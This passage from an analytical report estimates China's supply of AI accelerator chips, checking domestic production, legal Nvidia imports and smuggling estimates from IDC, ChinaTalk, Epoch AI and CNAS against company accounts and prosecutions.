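A revenue model's estimate could therefore have been off by about a quarter in either direction because of the price alone, even though Cambricon has audited sales and almost no other business.

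### The target for 2026

Forecasts for Cambricon in 2026 start from the mistaken figure for 2025. Invezz's *Chinese firm reportedly planning to triple output to fill Nvidia-sized gap* (2025), summarising a Bloomberg report, says that Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, up to 300,000 of them Siyuan 590s and 690s. News outlets described this as more than triple the 2025 total, which is correct if that total was Goldman's figure of 142,000. Cambricon actually sold 110,200, so the plan would be a 4.5-fold increase. Deliveries of the more advanced 590s and 690s alone could reach 2.7 times the 2025 total.

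TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) doubts that Cambricon can get enough of SMIC's capacity. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* adds that only 20% of Cambricon's 590 and 690 chips work, and warns that output could therefore fall far below the company's delivery target. But a delivery target should already allow for defective chips, so subtracting them again would count the loss twice.

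Cambricon ended 2025 with 4.94 billion yuan of inventory, enough for about 188,000 chips at that year's cost per chip. It was clearly preparing for rapid growth, but it would have needed far more material to deliver 500,000 chips.

### Companies with prospectuses

Several smaller chipmakers have gone public or applied to, which should make their chips easier to count. ChinaTalk considers its domestic total more reliable than its figures for smuggled or rented chips because analysts can derive unit counts from company reports. The table compares ChinaTalk's totals with IDC's figures for 2025. IDC gave percentages for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar, which are converted here to card counts using IDC's total of 1.65 million cards for all Chinese vendors.

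| Company | ChinaTalk, total sold | IDC, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | about 82,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | not given |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | about 50,000 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | about 66,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | not given |
| Biren | 12,000 | not given |

ChinaTalk's estimate for Iluvatar is probably copied from the company's own figure, so the close match between them doesn't show how well ChinaTalk estimates. ChinaTalk gives 53,000 as of 30 June 2025, and Cunningham reports that the company had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. Finet reports that Iluvatar opened its Hong Kong share offering in December 2025, so the likely source of both figures is a prospectus with accounts up to June.

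Iluvatar's revenue offers a check on IDC's figure for the company. An article on the investment platform Webull puts revenue at 189 million yuan in 2022, 540 million in 2024 and 324 million in the first half of 2025. If 2023 revenue was between the 2022 and 2024 figures, the 52,000 chips sold over the whole period brought in roughly 24,000 to 31,000 yuan each. At that price, Iluvatar would have had to earn about three times as much in the second half of 2025 as in the first to ship 50,000 chips that year. That is possible in a year of shortages, but IDC may also have counted cheaper cards or overestimated shipments.

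ChinaTalk's figure of 12,000 for Biren is consistent with the company's disclosure, which Cunningham gives as more than 10,000 GPUs deployed. The disclosure is a minimum, so it cannot show whether 12,000 is too low.

IDC's count of MetaX chips for 2025 alone is 2.6 times ChinaTalk's count for all years, so they cannot both be right for the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's count may stop earlier, as its counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame do. If so, ChinaTalk added mid-2025 totals for some companies to end-of-year totals for Huawei, which made the smaller firms look smaller than they were. Raising MetaX to IDC's figure would add about 10,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total, almost exactly the amount that lowering Cambricon to 135,300 chips would remove.

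A unit count from Moore Threads would need the same kind of adjustment as Cambricon's, because the company doesn't make only AI chips. Its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), reports 2024 revenue of more than 400 million yuan and describes the company as a maker of "full-function" GPUs. A broker's note, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025), lists professional graphics, desktop GPUs and smaller integrated chips among its products, as well as AI processors. ChinaTalk counts 25,000 AI chips but doesn't explain how it separated them from the company's other chips.

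Company filings also sometimes repeat trackers' estimates. Enflame's *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2026), a draft prospectus, states that foreign companies held nearly 60% of China's market for AI accelerator cards in 2025. Its source is IDC, whose data give Nvidia and AMD a combined 59%, so the prospectus adds no independent evidence about market share.

### T-Head, the largest and least documented

Alibaba's chip unit T-Head accounts for 39% of the non-Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count, but there is almost nothing to check that figure against. ChinaTalk gives a total of 470,000 T-Head chips without showing how it was derived. IDC's figure of 265,000 for 2025 is compatible with that total if T-Head sold another 205,000 in other years. Even Alibaba's accounts would help little, because T-Head's sales to the rest of the group cancel out when Alibaba consolidates its results.

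An error in the estimate for T-Head would affect China's total more than the known error for Cambricon. ChinaTalk values a T-Head chip at 0.15 H100e, so if the true number of chips were half the estimated 470,000, the total would fall by about 35,000 H100e. That is nearly four times the effect of correcting Cambricon's figure. Kunlunxin's estimated 200,000 chips also can't be checked against a company count, but halving that estimate would lower the total by only about 13,000 H100e.

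### What carries over to Huawei

IDC's accuracy on Cambricon is weak evidence that its Huawei figure is right, because IDC could have read Cambricon's sales in the annual report but had no such number for Huawei, which is unlisted. TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in 2015 annual report* (2026) reports that Huawei had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan in 2025. If the Financial Times was right that AI chips brought in $7.5 billion, they made up about 6% of that revenue, whereas data-centre products made up 99.7% of Cambricon's.

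A revenue model for Huawei therefore starts from a much less reliable sales figure and requires price assumptions for at least two chips. A reasonable price assumption could make an estimate for Cambricon wrong by a quarter, and an error of that size is closer to the best case than to the typical one.

Cambricon's results also weaken the argument that the official figure of 200,000 Huawei chips is plausible as a count of domestically made chips. That argument relies on JP Morgan's estimate of Huawei's dies from SMIC. The same research estimated at most 30,000 chips for Cambricon in a year when the company made more than 100,000. Chips already in production may explain most of that gap. If they don't, JP Morgan underestimated SMIC's output, and Huawei's domestic production was probably higher than JP Morgan's figure implies.

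## Nvidia chips sold legally to China

Legal imports should be the easiest part of China's supply to count, because Nvidia publishes audited sales and, from late 2022, sold China special versions of its chips that buyers elsewhere had little reason to want. But Nvidia reports sales in dollars, not numbers of chips, and does not consistently break them down by model.

### Revenue divided by price

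Analysts usually divide revenue by price, as in the Cambricon example. For the H20 in 2024, the widely reported revenue of $12 billion and Epoch AI's price range give:

$12 billion ÷ $10,000–15,000 per chip = 800,000 to 1.2 million H20s

The equally well-known figure of one million H20s falls in the middle of this range, but the match proves little, because the $12 billion was calculated from the million. *Nvidia set to make $12bn from AI chip sales in China* (2024), a Financial Times story from July 2024 published in The Irish Times, reported that analysts forecast deliveries of more than one million H20s in the coming months. The Financial Times multiplied this by a price of $12,000 to $13,000 per chip to get the revenue.

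In February 2025, Fortune (2025) gave the same two numbers as an estimate of what Nvidia had already shipped, and *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* (Mo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated them in March. Both cited unnamed analysts. Fortune also described the $12 billion as part of annual revenue of $60.9 billion, but the $60.9 billion was Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2024, before H20 sales began.

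Nvidia's accounts offer a better test. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, which Epoch AI calculates was about 13% of its revenue from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI applies roughly the same share to the previous fiscal year, which nearly matches calendar 2024 and brought in $102.3 billion of such revenue. With the middle of its price range for each year, the calculation is:

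Year to January 2025: 0.13 × $102.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million H20s

Quarter to April 2025: $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 400,000 H20s

The sum, 1.49 million, almost exactly matches the total that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI's data. The reported one million for 2024 has an R of 0.92 against 1.09 million.

The 13% share is firm for the last quarter but a guess for the year before it. Epoch AI supports the figure with China's share of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, which includes sales of graphics cards for games. 13% was probably too high at first. The Irish Times reports that Nvidia's total sales in China were $2.5 billion in the quarter to April 2024, or about 9% of its revenue.

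A later change in Nvidia's accounting suggests a higher count. In fiscal 2026 the company began assigning sales to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years. On the new basis, Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) gives China revenue of $25.0 billion for the year to January 2025, or 19% of the total. Using 19% instead of 13% would raise the year's H20 count to about 1.6 million. But Nvidia warns that customers may ship products elsewhere, and a server maker such as Lenovo, which is based in Hong Kong, sells its machines around the world. So 1.6 million is better treated as a high-end figure than as a rival estimate.

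The heise online article *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* noted that one million was well above the figure in a study from the end of 2024, which found that the leading Chinese buyers, ByteDance and Tencent, had together bought fewer than half a million Nvidia accelerators. Both figures could be right if Alibaba and many smaller customers bought the rest.

An estimate can count chips correctly but still get computing power wrong if it has the wrong mix of models. Blablová and Rahman wrote that most of the million chips legally delivered in 2024 were H800s and H20s, but H800 sales had ended in October 2023. A million chips split evenly between the two models would have nearly four times the computing power of a million H20s.

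### What the counts rest on

ChinaTalk reports Epoch AI's counts for four Nvidia models. The prices below are the ranges that Epoch AI uses.

| Chip | Legal sales counted | Chips | H100e | Assumed price | Least certain input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | until October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,000 | $10,000–15,000 | China's share of world sales |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,000 | $10,000–15,000 | split of revenue with the H800 |
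| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,000 | $25,000–35,000 | split of revenue with the A800 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 224,000 | $10,000–15,000 | share of 2024 revenue |

The counts are much less exact than they look. With revenue held fixed, lowering the H20's price from the top of Epoch AI's ranges to the bottom raises the total from 1.24 million to 1.79 million.

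ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports total 460,000 H100e, including about 22,000 H100e of AMD chips, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. It attributes most of the uncertainty to the A100. This was the only one of the four Nvidia models sold worldwide, so Epoch AI had to infer how many went to China from Nvidia's disclosures about its revenue there. If extra A100s alone raised the total to 570,000 H100e, China would have bought about 540,000 A100s, nearly three times the central estimate.

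ChinaTalk may also have misread what the A100 figure covers. It describes the 197,789 chips as purchases over the two years from the A100's release in 2020 to the October 2022 controls, but Epoch AI's Nvidia data start in 2022. At $12,200 each, the chips would have cost $2.4 billion, or 21% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue for the year to January 2023. China had supplied more than a quarter of Nvidia's total revenue in 2021, so 21% is about right for a year when the controls cut off sales in the autumn. The figure therefore looks like a count for 2022 alone. If China bought the same number of A100s again in 2020 and 2021 combined, ChinaTalk's legal total understates purchases by about 13%. It would be closer to the number of chips still working, because Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years and some of the earliest may have failed.

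For a given amount of spending, the split between A800s and H800s affects the number of chips much more than the total computing power. A billion dollars buys about 82,000 A800s, equivalent to 26,000 H100e, or 34,000 H800s, equivalent to 34,000 H100e. An analyst who assigned a billion dollars to the wrong model would be off by 48,000 chips but only 8,000 H100e.

### The B20 forecast

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 28 October 2024) argued that China was getting enough chips to build the world's largest cluster for training AI. Tom's Hardware reported that SemiAnalysis projected legal sales of 900,000 H20s in 2024 and more than a million B20s in 2025. The B20 was to be a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for the Chinese market.

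The H20 projection has an R of 0.83 against the 1.09 million chips derived from Nvidia's accounts, or 0.90 against the widely reported figure of 1 million. This is a good result, but the projection was made with only two months of the year left. Nvidia never sold the B20 in China, so the later figure for that chip is zero and R is undefined.

The B20 forecast failed because of US policy. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence even for the H20, which left Nvidia little prospect of selling a successor freely. Demand was strong enough for a million chips. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*, citing The Information, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. At $11,400 each, that is 1.4 million chips, more than three times what Nvidia delivered in the quarter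 to April. Some buyers may have ordered early for fear of a ban, but the orders still suggest that SemiAnalysis judged demand well.

Nvidia also misjudged the politics, and took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. Companies record such charges at cost, so if an H20 cost less to make than it sold for, the charge covers the equivalent of at least 395,000 chips.

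SemiAnalysis made a similar mistake after the US administration signalled in late July 2025 that it might allow H20 sales again (Fortune, 2025). In September, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell at least its existing stock, which they put at several hundred thousand chips. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, sales under the new licences came to about $60 million, enough for roughly 5,000 H20s. The forecast was too high by a factor of at least 40. Nvidia's charge suggests that SemiAnalysis was right about the size of the stock, but Beijing had turned against the chip.

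Both forecasts failed because each treated one policy outcome as settled when it still depended on a decision in Washington or Beijing. Better data on prices or production would not have fixed them. Grunewald's forecast for the H200 later failed for the same reason. These errors should not count against SemiAnalysis's ability to measure shipments, since the 900,000 figure is a fairer test of that. But they are a reason to doubt any projection of China's future supply that gives a single number for legal imports without stating which rules it assumes.

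### IDC's 2.2 million cards

IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China in 2025, which Khaleej Times gives as 55% of the market. That count looks impossible given Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold 400,000 H20s in the quarter to April and another 5,000 under the August licences. The first weeks of January, which fall in Nvidia's previous fiscal year, would add about 80,000 at the average rate for 2024. The total is about 490,000 H20s, which leaves 1.7 million cards unexplained.

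Late deliveries can't fully explain IDC's figure. Server makers may have installed H20s in 2025 that Nvidia had sold them in 2024, and IDC may count a card only when the finished server ships. But Nvidia had sold only about 1.5 million H20s in total. Even if all of them had reached users in 2025, IDC's figure would still include 700,000 other cards.

Smuggled chips would not appear as sales to China in Nvidia's accounts, but there are probably too few of them to explain the gap. The upper end of ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is 565,000 H100e, which would account for a third of the gap if every chip were an H100. It is also unclear how a survey of vendors would capture smuggled chips.

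Cheaper cards are a better explanation. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China was $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026. If all of it had come from 2.2 million cards, the average price would have been about $8,900, well below the price of an H20. Subtracting H20 sales leaves $15.0 billion, or at most $8,800 for each of the 1.7 million unexplained cards. That is far too little for H100s but could pay for workstation cards or weaker data-centre cards.

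The H20 was the most powerful of three chips Nvidia had designed for China, according to Fortune, so the company also had weaker chips to sell there. Epoch AI sets sales of lower-grade data-centre cards to zero because it has so little information about them. Sales of one of these cards, the L40, may have been sizeable, as an analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of sales worldwide in 2023.

The $15.0 billion also includes gaming cards, networking equipment and chips for cars, so revenue from AI cards was smaller. At least some of the $15.0 billion probably came from data-centre products, because otherwise China would have accounted for two-thirds of the $22.2 billion that Nvidia earned worldwide outside data centres that year. Some of the data-centre revenue may have come from servers that Chinese companies sold or used abroad.

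IDC's AMD figure also suggests a broad definition. IDC counted about 160,000 AMD cards in China in 2025, while ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts all purchases of the MI308X, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's H20, at 32,500. For both Nvidia and AMD, IDC's count is four to five times the number of leading AI chips that the other evidence supports.

According to its later filings, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips, such as the H20, to China between late January and late April 2026. But the later IDC report covered by TechNode gave Nvidia 34% of the Chinese market. If that share is for the first half of 2026, as the report's comparison with Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2025 suggests, IDC must be counting other Nvidia products.

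IDC could also have overestimated Nvidia's shipments. Without knowing what IDC counts as a card, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from differences in scope and how much from error.

If IDC counts Nvidia's small cards, its figure of 812,000 Huawei chips probably includes small cards too. IDC's close match with Cambricon's accounts does not show whether IDC counts small chips, because Cambricon sold so few of them in 2025 that including them barely changes the total.

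Market shares depend even more on which chips are counted. If Nvidia's total included only the 490,000 H20s and IDC's other figures stayed the same, Chinese vendors would have had 72% of the market in 2025 instead of 41%. The 72% figure would overstate their share if their own totals include many small cards.

Epoch AI's narrower definition could instead leave out real computing power. If the 1.7 million unexplained cards exist and each has the arithmetic performance of an H20, they add about 255,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all legal imports. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has published which models the cards are.

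## Chips smuggled into China

No company's accounts cover the chips that reach China in breach of US rules, so researchers start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found and guess how much smuggling those cases miss. Their central estimates have grown from a few hundred chips for 2023 to 466,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. None of these estimates includes computing capacity rented abroad or the smuggled HBM that went into Huawei's own chips.

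In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated in *AI chip smuggling into China* that hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. CNAS (2023) gave the same best guess three weeks later and considered the low thousands plausible. Both papers gave reasons to expect larger operations. Grunewald and Aird pointed out that the US performance limits were fixed, so the gap between the chips China could buy legally and those on sale elsewhere would keep widening.

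They also forecast how many chips would be smuggled in 2025 if Chinese actors tried to smuggle chips on a large scale and the US government took no new steps to stop them. They estimated that many small purchases from distributors would yield about 1,500 chips, and bulk purchases by a few cloud companies about 14,000. Their overall estimate was 5,500, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. They set it below the bulk-buying figure partly because they suspected that large-scale smuggling was harder than it looked.

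### 140,000 chips in 2024

By 2025 several newspapers had found sellers in China offering hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, built the CNAS estimate from those reports. They assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers were active, since the Wall Street Journal had found about 70, and that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Taking the middle of each range in ratio terms gives:

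75 sellers × 130 chips a month × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips

Their simulation also included a 20% chance that a few cloud companies abroad were buying chips in bulk and sending a large share of them to China. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,000 to 772,000.

The estimate of 140,000 chips depends mainly on how many each seller sold. Grunewald and Fist collected press reports that suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month, which would make the total about 15,000. They used that average as the bottom of their range instead of the middle because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. That is a sensible reason to go higher, but most of the 140,000 then comes from an assumption about how common large sellers were, and nobody had counted them.

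A search of three Chinese online marketplaces offered a rough check. It turned up 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips. The calculation also measures unsold stock in December 2024, while the model estimates how many chips were smuggled over a year, so the similarity of the two numbers is weak evidence that either is right.

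Grunewald and Fist warned that they had focused on how smuggling could succeed and had probably understated the difficulties. Such caveats were easily lost; for example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites 140,000 chips without an uncertainty range, on the same page as the claim that Huawei can make only 200,000 chips a year.

### ChinaTalk's total

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS figure for 2024 as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would choose the best chips available. But CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, which are worth 0.32 H100e each. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's figure for that year is 36% higher.

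ChinaTalk ran its own similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. Adding the two years gives its total of 452,000.

ChinaTalk calculated its interval for the total, 193,500 to 1.345 million, by adding the two years' lower bounds together and doing the same with the upper bounds. This would be correct only if an error in one year's estimate always came with an equally extreme error in the same direction in the other's. The errors are probably related, but not perfectly, because the two models are so similar, so a true 90% interval would be narrower.

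### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published at the end of April, gives the highest of the three estimates. It puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains abroad and again from sales inside China, then combined the results.

The diversion method begins with a list of alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Two cases dominate it. Supermicro, an American server maker, accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for 111,000. Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

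1. It allows for chips that never reached China, by counting between half and all of the Supermicro chips and between none and all of the Megaspeed ones.
2. It takes off about 20% for false or exaggerated reports.
3. It divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, which it guesses is about 25%.

With the middle value for each uncertain case, the calculation is:

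(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation draws every input from a range. Its median is somewhat lower, at 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Epoch AI kept the CNAS ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widened the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, and it allowed for bigger sellers during the months when Washington blocked the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one firm sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. It then assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up for the rest. For 2024 the middle values give:

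75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

A few very large sellers raise the average well above the median, so the simulated totals are higher. For both years combined, the resale method's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also raised the bottom of the interval to 290,000, which is higher than for either method alone. This lower bound is probably too high, because the averaging treats the two methods' errors as independent, even though the methods share several cases and draw on the same newspaper investigations.

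### The detection rate

Epoch AI's 90% range for the detection rate runs from 10% to 80% in its main text, though a note gives the top as 60%. Applying these rates to the 153,000 H100e calculated above gives very different totals:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The top and bottom rows nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the whole diversion method, so almost all of the uncertainty could come from the detection rate. Nobody can measure that rate without already knowing the total. Epoch AI chose its value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%, respectively. It expects the rate to be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

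A single rate for every case is also questionable. If only a quarter of smuggling has come to light, then for every chip in the Supermicro case, smugglers moved three more that nobody has noticed. That seems more likely for small sellers than for schemes worth billions of dollars. Suppose instead that investigators have found 80% of the volume in large schemes and 10% in small ones:

161,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 + 30,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 400,000 H100e

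These rates are invented too, but they are no less plausible than a uniform 25%, and they lower the total by a third.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

US authorities arrested a co-founder of Supermicro and two colleagues on 19 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply an average of about $31,000 per chip, so those servers would account for about 16,000 chips, a fifth of the 80,000 on Epoch AI's list.

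Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Thailand's limited data-centre capacity as a reason to believe the larger number. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Running $2.5 billion of servers would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. OBON is therefore unlikely to have installed all the servers in Thailand, though this does not establish where they went.

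After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk increased the lower bound in its simulation, which raised its 2025 median from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. It had good reason to revise upwards. The old median already included an allowance for undiscovered smuggling, so a new case did not automatically justify a higher total. But the Supermicro scheme involved up to 141,000 H100e, which could have been more than half of the old figure, and it is more likely that one scheme was a smaller part of a larger trade. The estimate still rests on very little data, since one indictment raised it by 30%.

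The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's list includes the other 50,000. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. However, Grunewald reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

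The diversion calculation gives about 435,000 H100e if none of the 50,000 chips reached China and 790,000 if all of them did. A dispute over one company's warehouses can move the national estimate by 355,000 H100e because the model multiplies every detected chip by four.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it had cut the company off. Those imports make it harder to rely on Nvidia's knowledge of where Megaspeed's chips are, but they are not evidence that any chips went on to China.

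Together the two cases account for 83% of the chips on Epoch AI's list, and both involve a company abroad buying in bulk. Grunewald and Fist had estimated only a 20% chance that this route was in use in 2024. If the allegations are true, the CNAS model gave too little weight to what became the main channel by 2025.

### Cases since April 2026

Most of the newer cases are small compared with these two. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers containing B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that is 1,040 chips, or about 2,600 H100e. In October, US authorities arrested a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To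 China*. Those servers would hold perhaps 10,000 chips. Even if every chip in both cases reached China before the end of 2025, they would add only about 7% to Epoch AI's count.

Epoch AI leaves out smuggling attempts that are known to have failed, so seized chips don't add to its estimate. Malaysian customs seized 72 server units in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another interception.

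In November, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* described at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive unrelated to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, allegedly helped to arrange. Grunewald, citing that report, writes that the companies involved moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know Alice Huang. That would be 50% more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

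EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* notes that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that the account did not establish how much hardware physically reached China. It is also unclear how many of the 240,000 chips Megaspeed bought, and Epoch AI has already counted part of Megaspeed's purchases.

If all 240,000 were smuggled and none overlapped with earlier cases, the known cases would total 397,000 chips, or 85% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. That could mean that most smuggling has now been detected and the median was about right. But if the detection rate is still 25%, China would have received 1.6 million smuggled chips. Even under these assumptions, the report doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

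### The share of Blackwell chips

The published estimates are closer in chips than in computing power. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54% higher in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. At ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 H100e per chip, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would be worth about 404,000 H100e, which is 76,000 less than Epoch AI's estimate. The mix of chip models therefore accounts for a little under half of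 the 168,000 H100e difference between the two estimates, and the number of chips accounts for the rest.

The same 280,000 chips would equal 280,000 H100e if none were Blackwells and about 616,000 if 80% were. Epoch AI's evidence for an even split between Blackwells and other chips includes a Financial Times investigation, which found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and widely available model on the Chinese black market in mid-2025. Epoch AI also relies on the Supermicro case, where it assumes half the chips were B200s, and on Megaspeed, where it assumes 80% were.

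The newest report, Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, points the other way. It says most of the 240,000 chips were H100s and H200s, from the older Hopper generation. Epoch AI's medians imply that about 280,000 Hoppers were smuggled over the two years, so one network would have supplied most of them. Either the total was higher than Epoch AI estimates, or the 240,000 includes chips that stayed abroad. We can't tell from prices which chip models the network handled, because $7.5 billion for 240,000 chips is the same average price per chip as in the Supermicro case.

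### "A drop in the bucket"

One case on Epoch AI's list, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, ended in a plea deal. Nvidia has long played down smuggling, but its position is now hard to defend. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of a July 2025 Financial Times story, quotes the company as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

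In October 2026 an Israeli security firm identified 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom. Nvidia responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This claim can be reconciled with the estimates, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That amount can matter a great deal to China even if it has little effect on Nvidia's sales.

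Nvidia also told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", because it services only authorised products. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much of this hardware can run in large clusters. These doubts don't affect estimates of how many chips were smuggled, but they are a reason not to treat a smuggled H100e as equal to a legal one. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this question, because evidence of widespread smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its exports.

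A better argument for scepticism is that so little smuggling has been documented. The 1,776 chips in the plea deal are about 1% of Epoch AI's list. The Financial Times put sales during three months of the H20 ban at $1 billion or more, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Four quarters at that rate would total 176,000 H100e, just over a third of Epoch AI's median for 2025, though actual sales may have been higher.

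The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, described earlier, is the best evidence against a very low total, because it doesn't depend on known cases or counts of sellers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds it consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The $3.2 billion difference equals about 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, or 50,000 to 70,000 if importers declared black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times higher.

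Smuggling may not explain all of that gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they first sent them, so a Malaysian server that reached China through a legitimate dealer in a third country could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Not every server contains AI chips, either. But Malaysia is only one route, and if smuggling explained even half the gap, it would amount to tens of thousands of chips.

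### Were the estimates too low?

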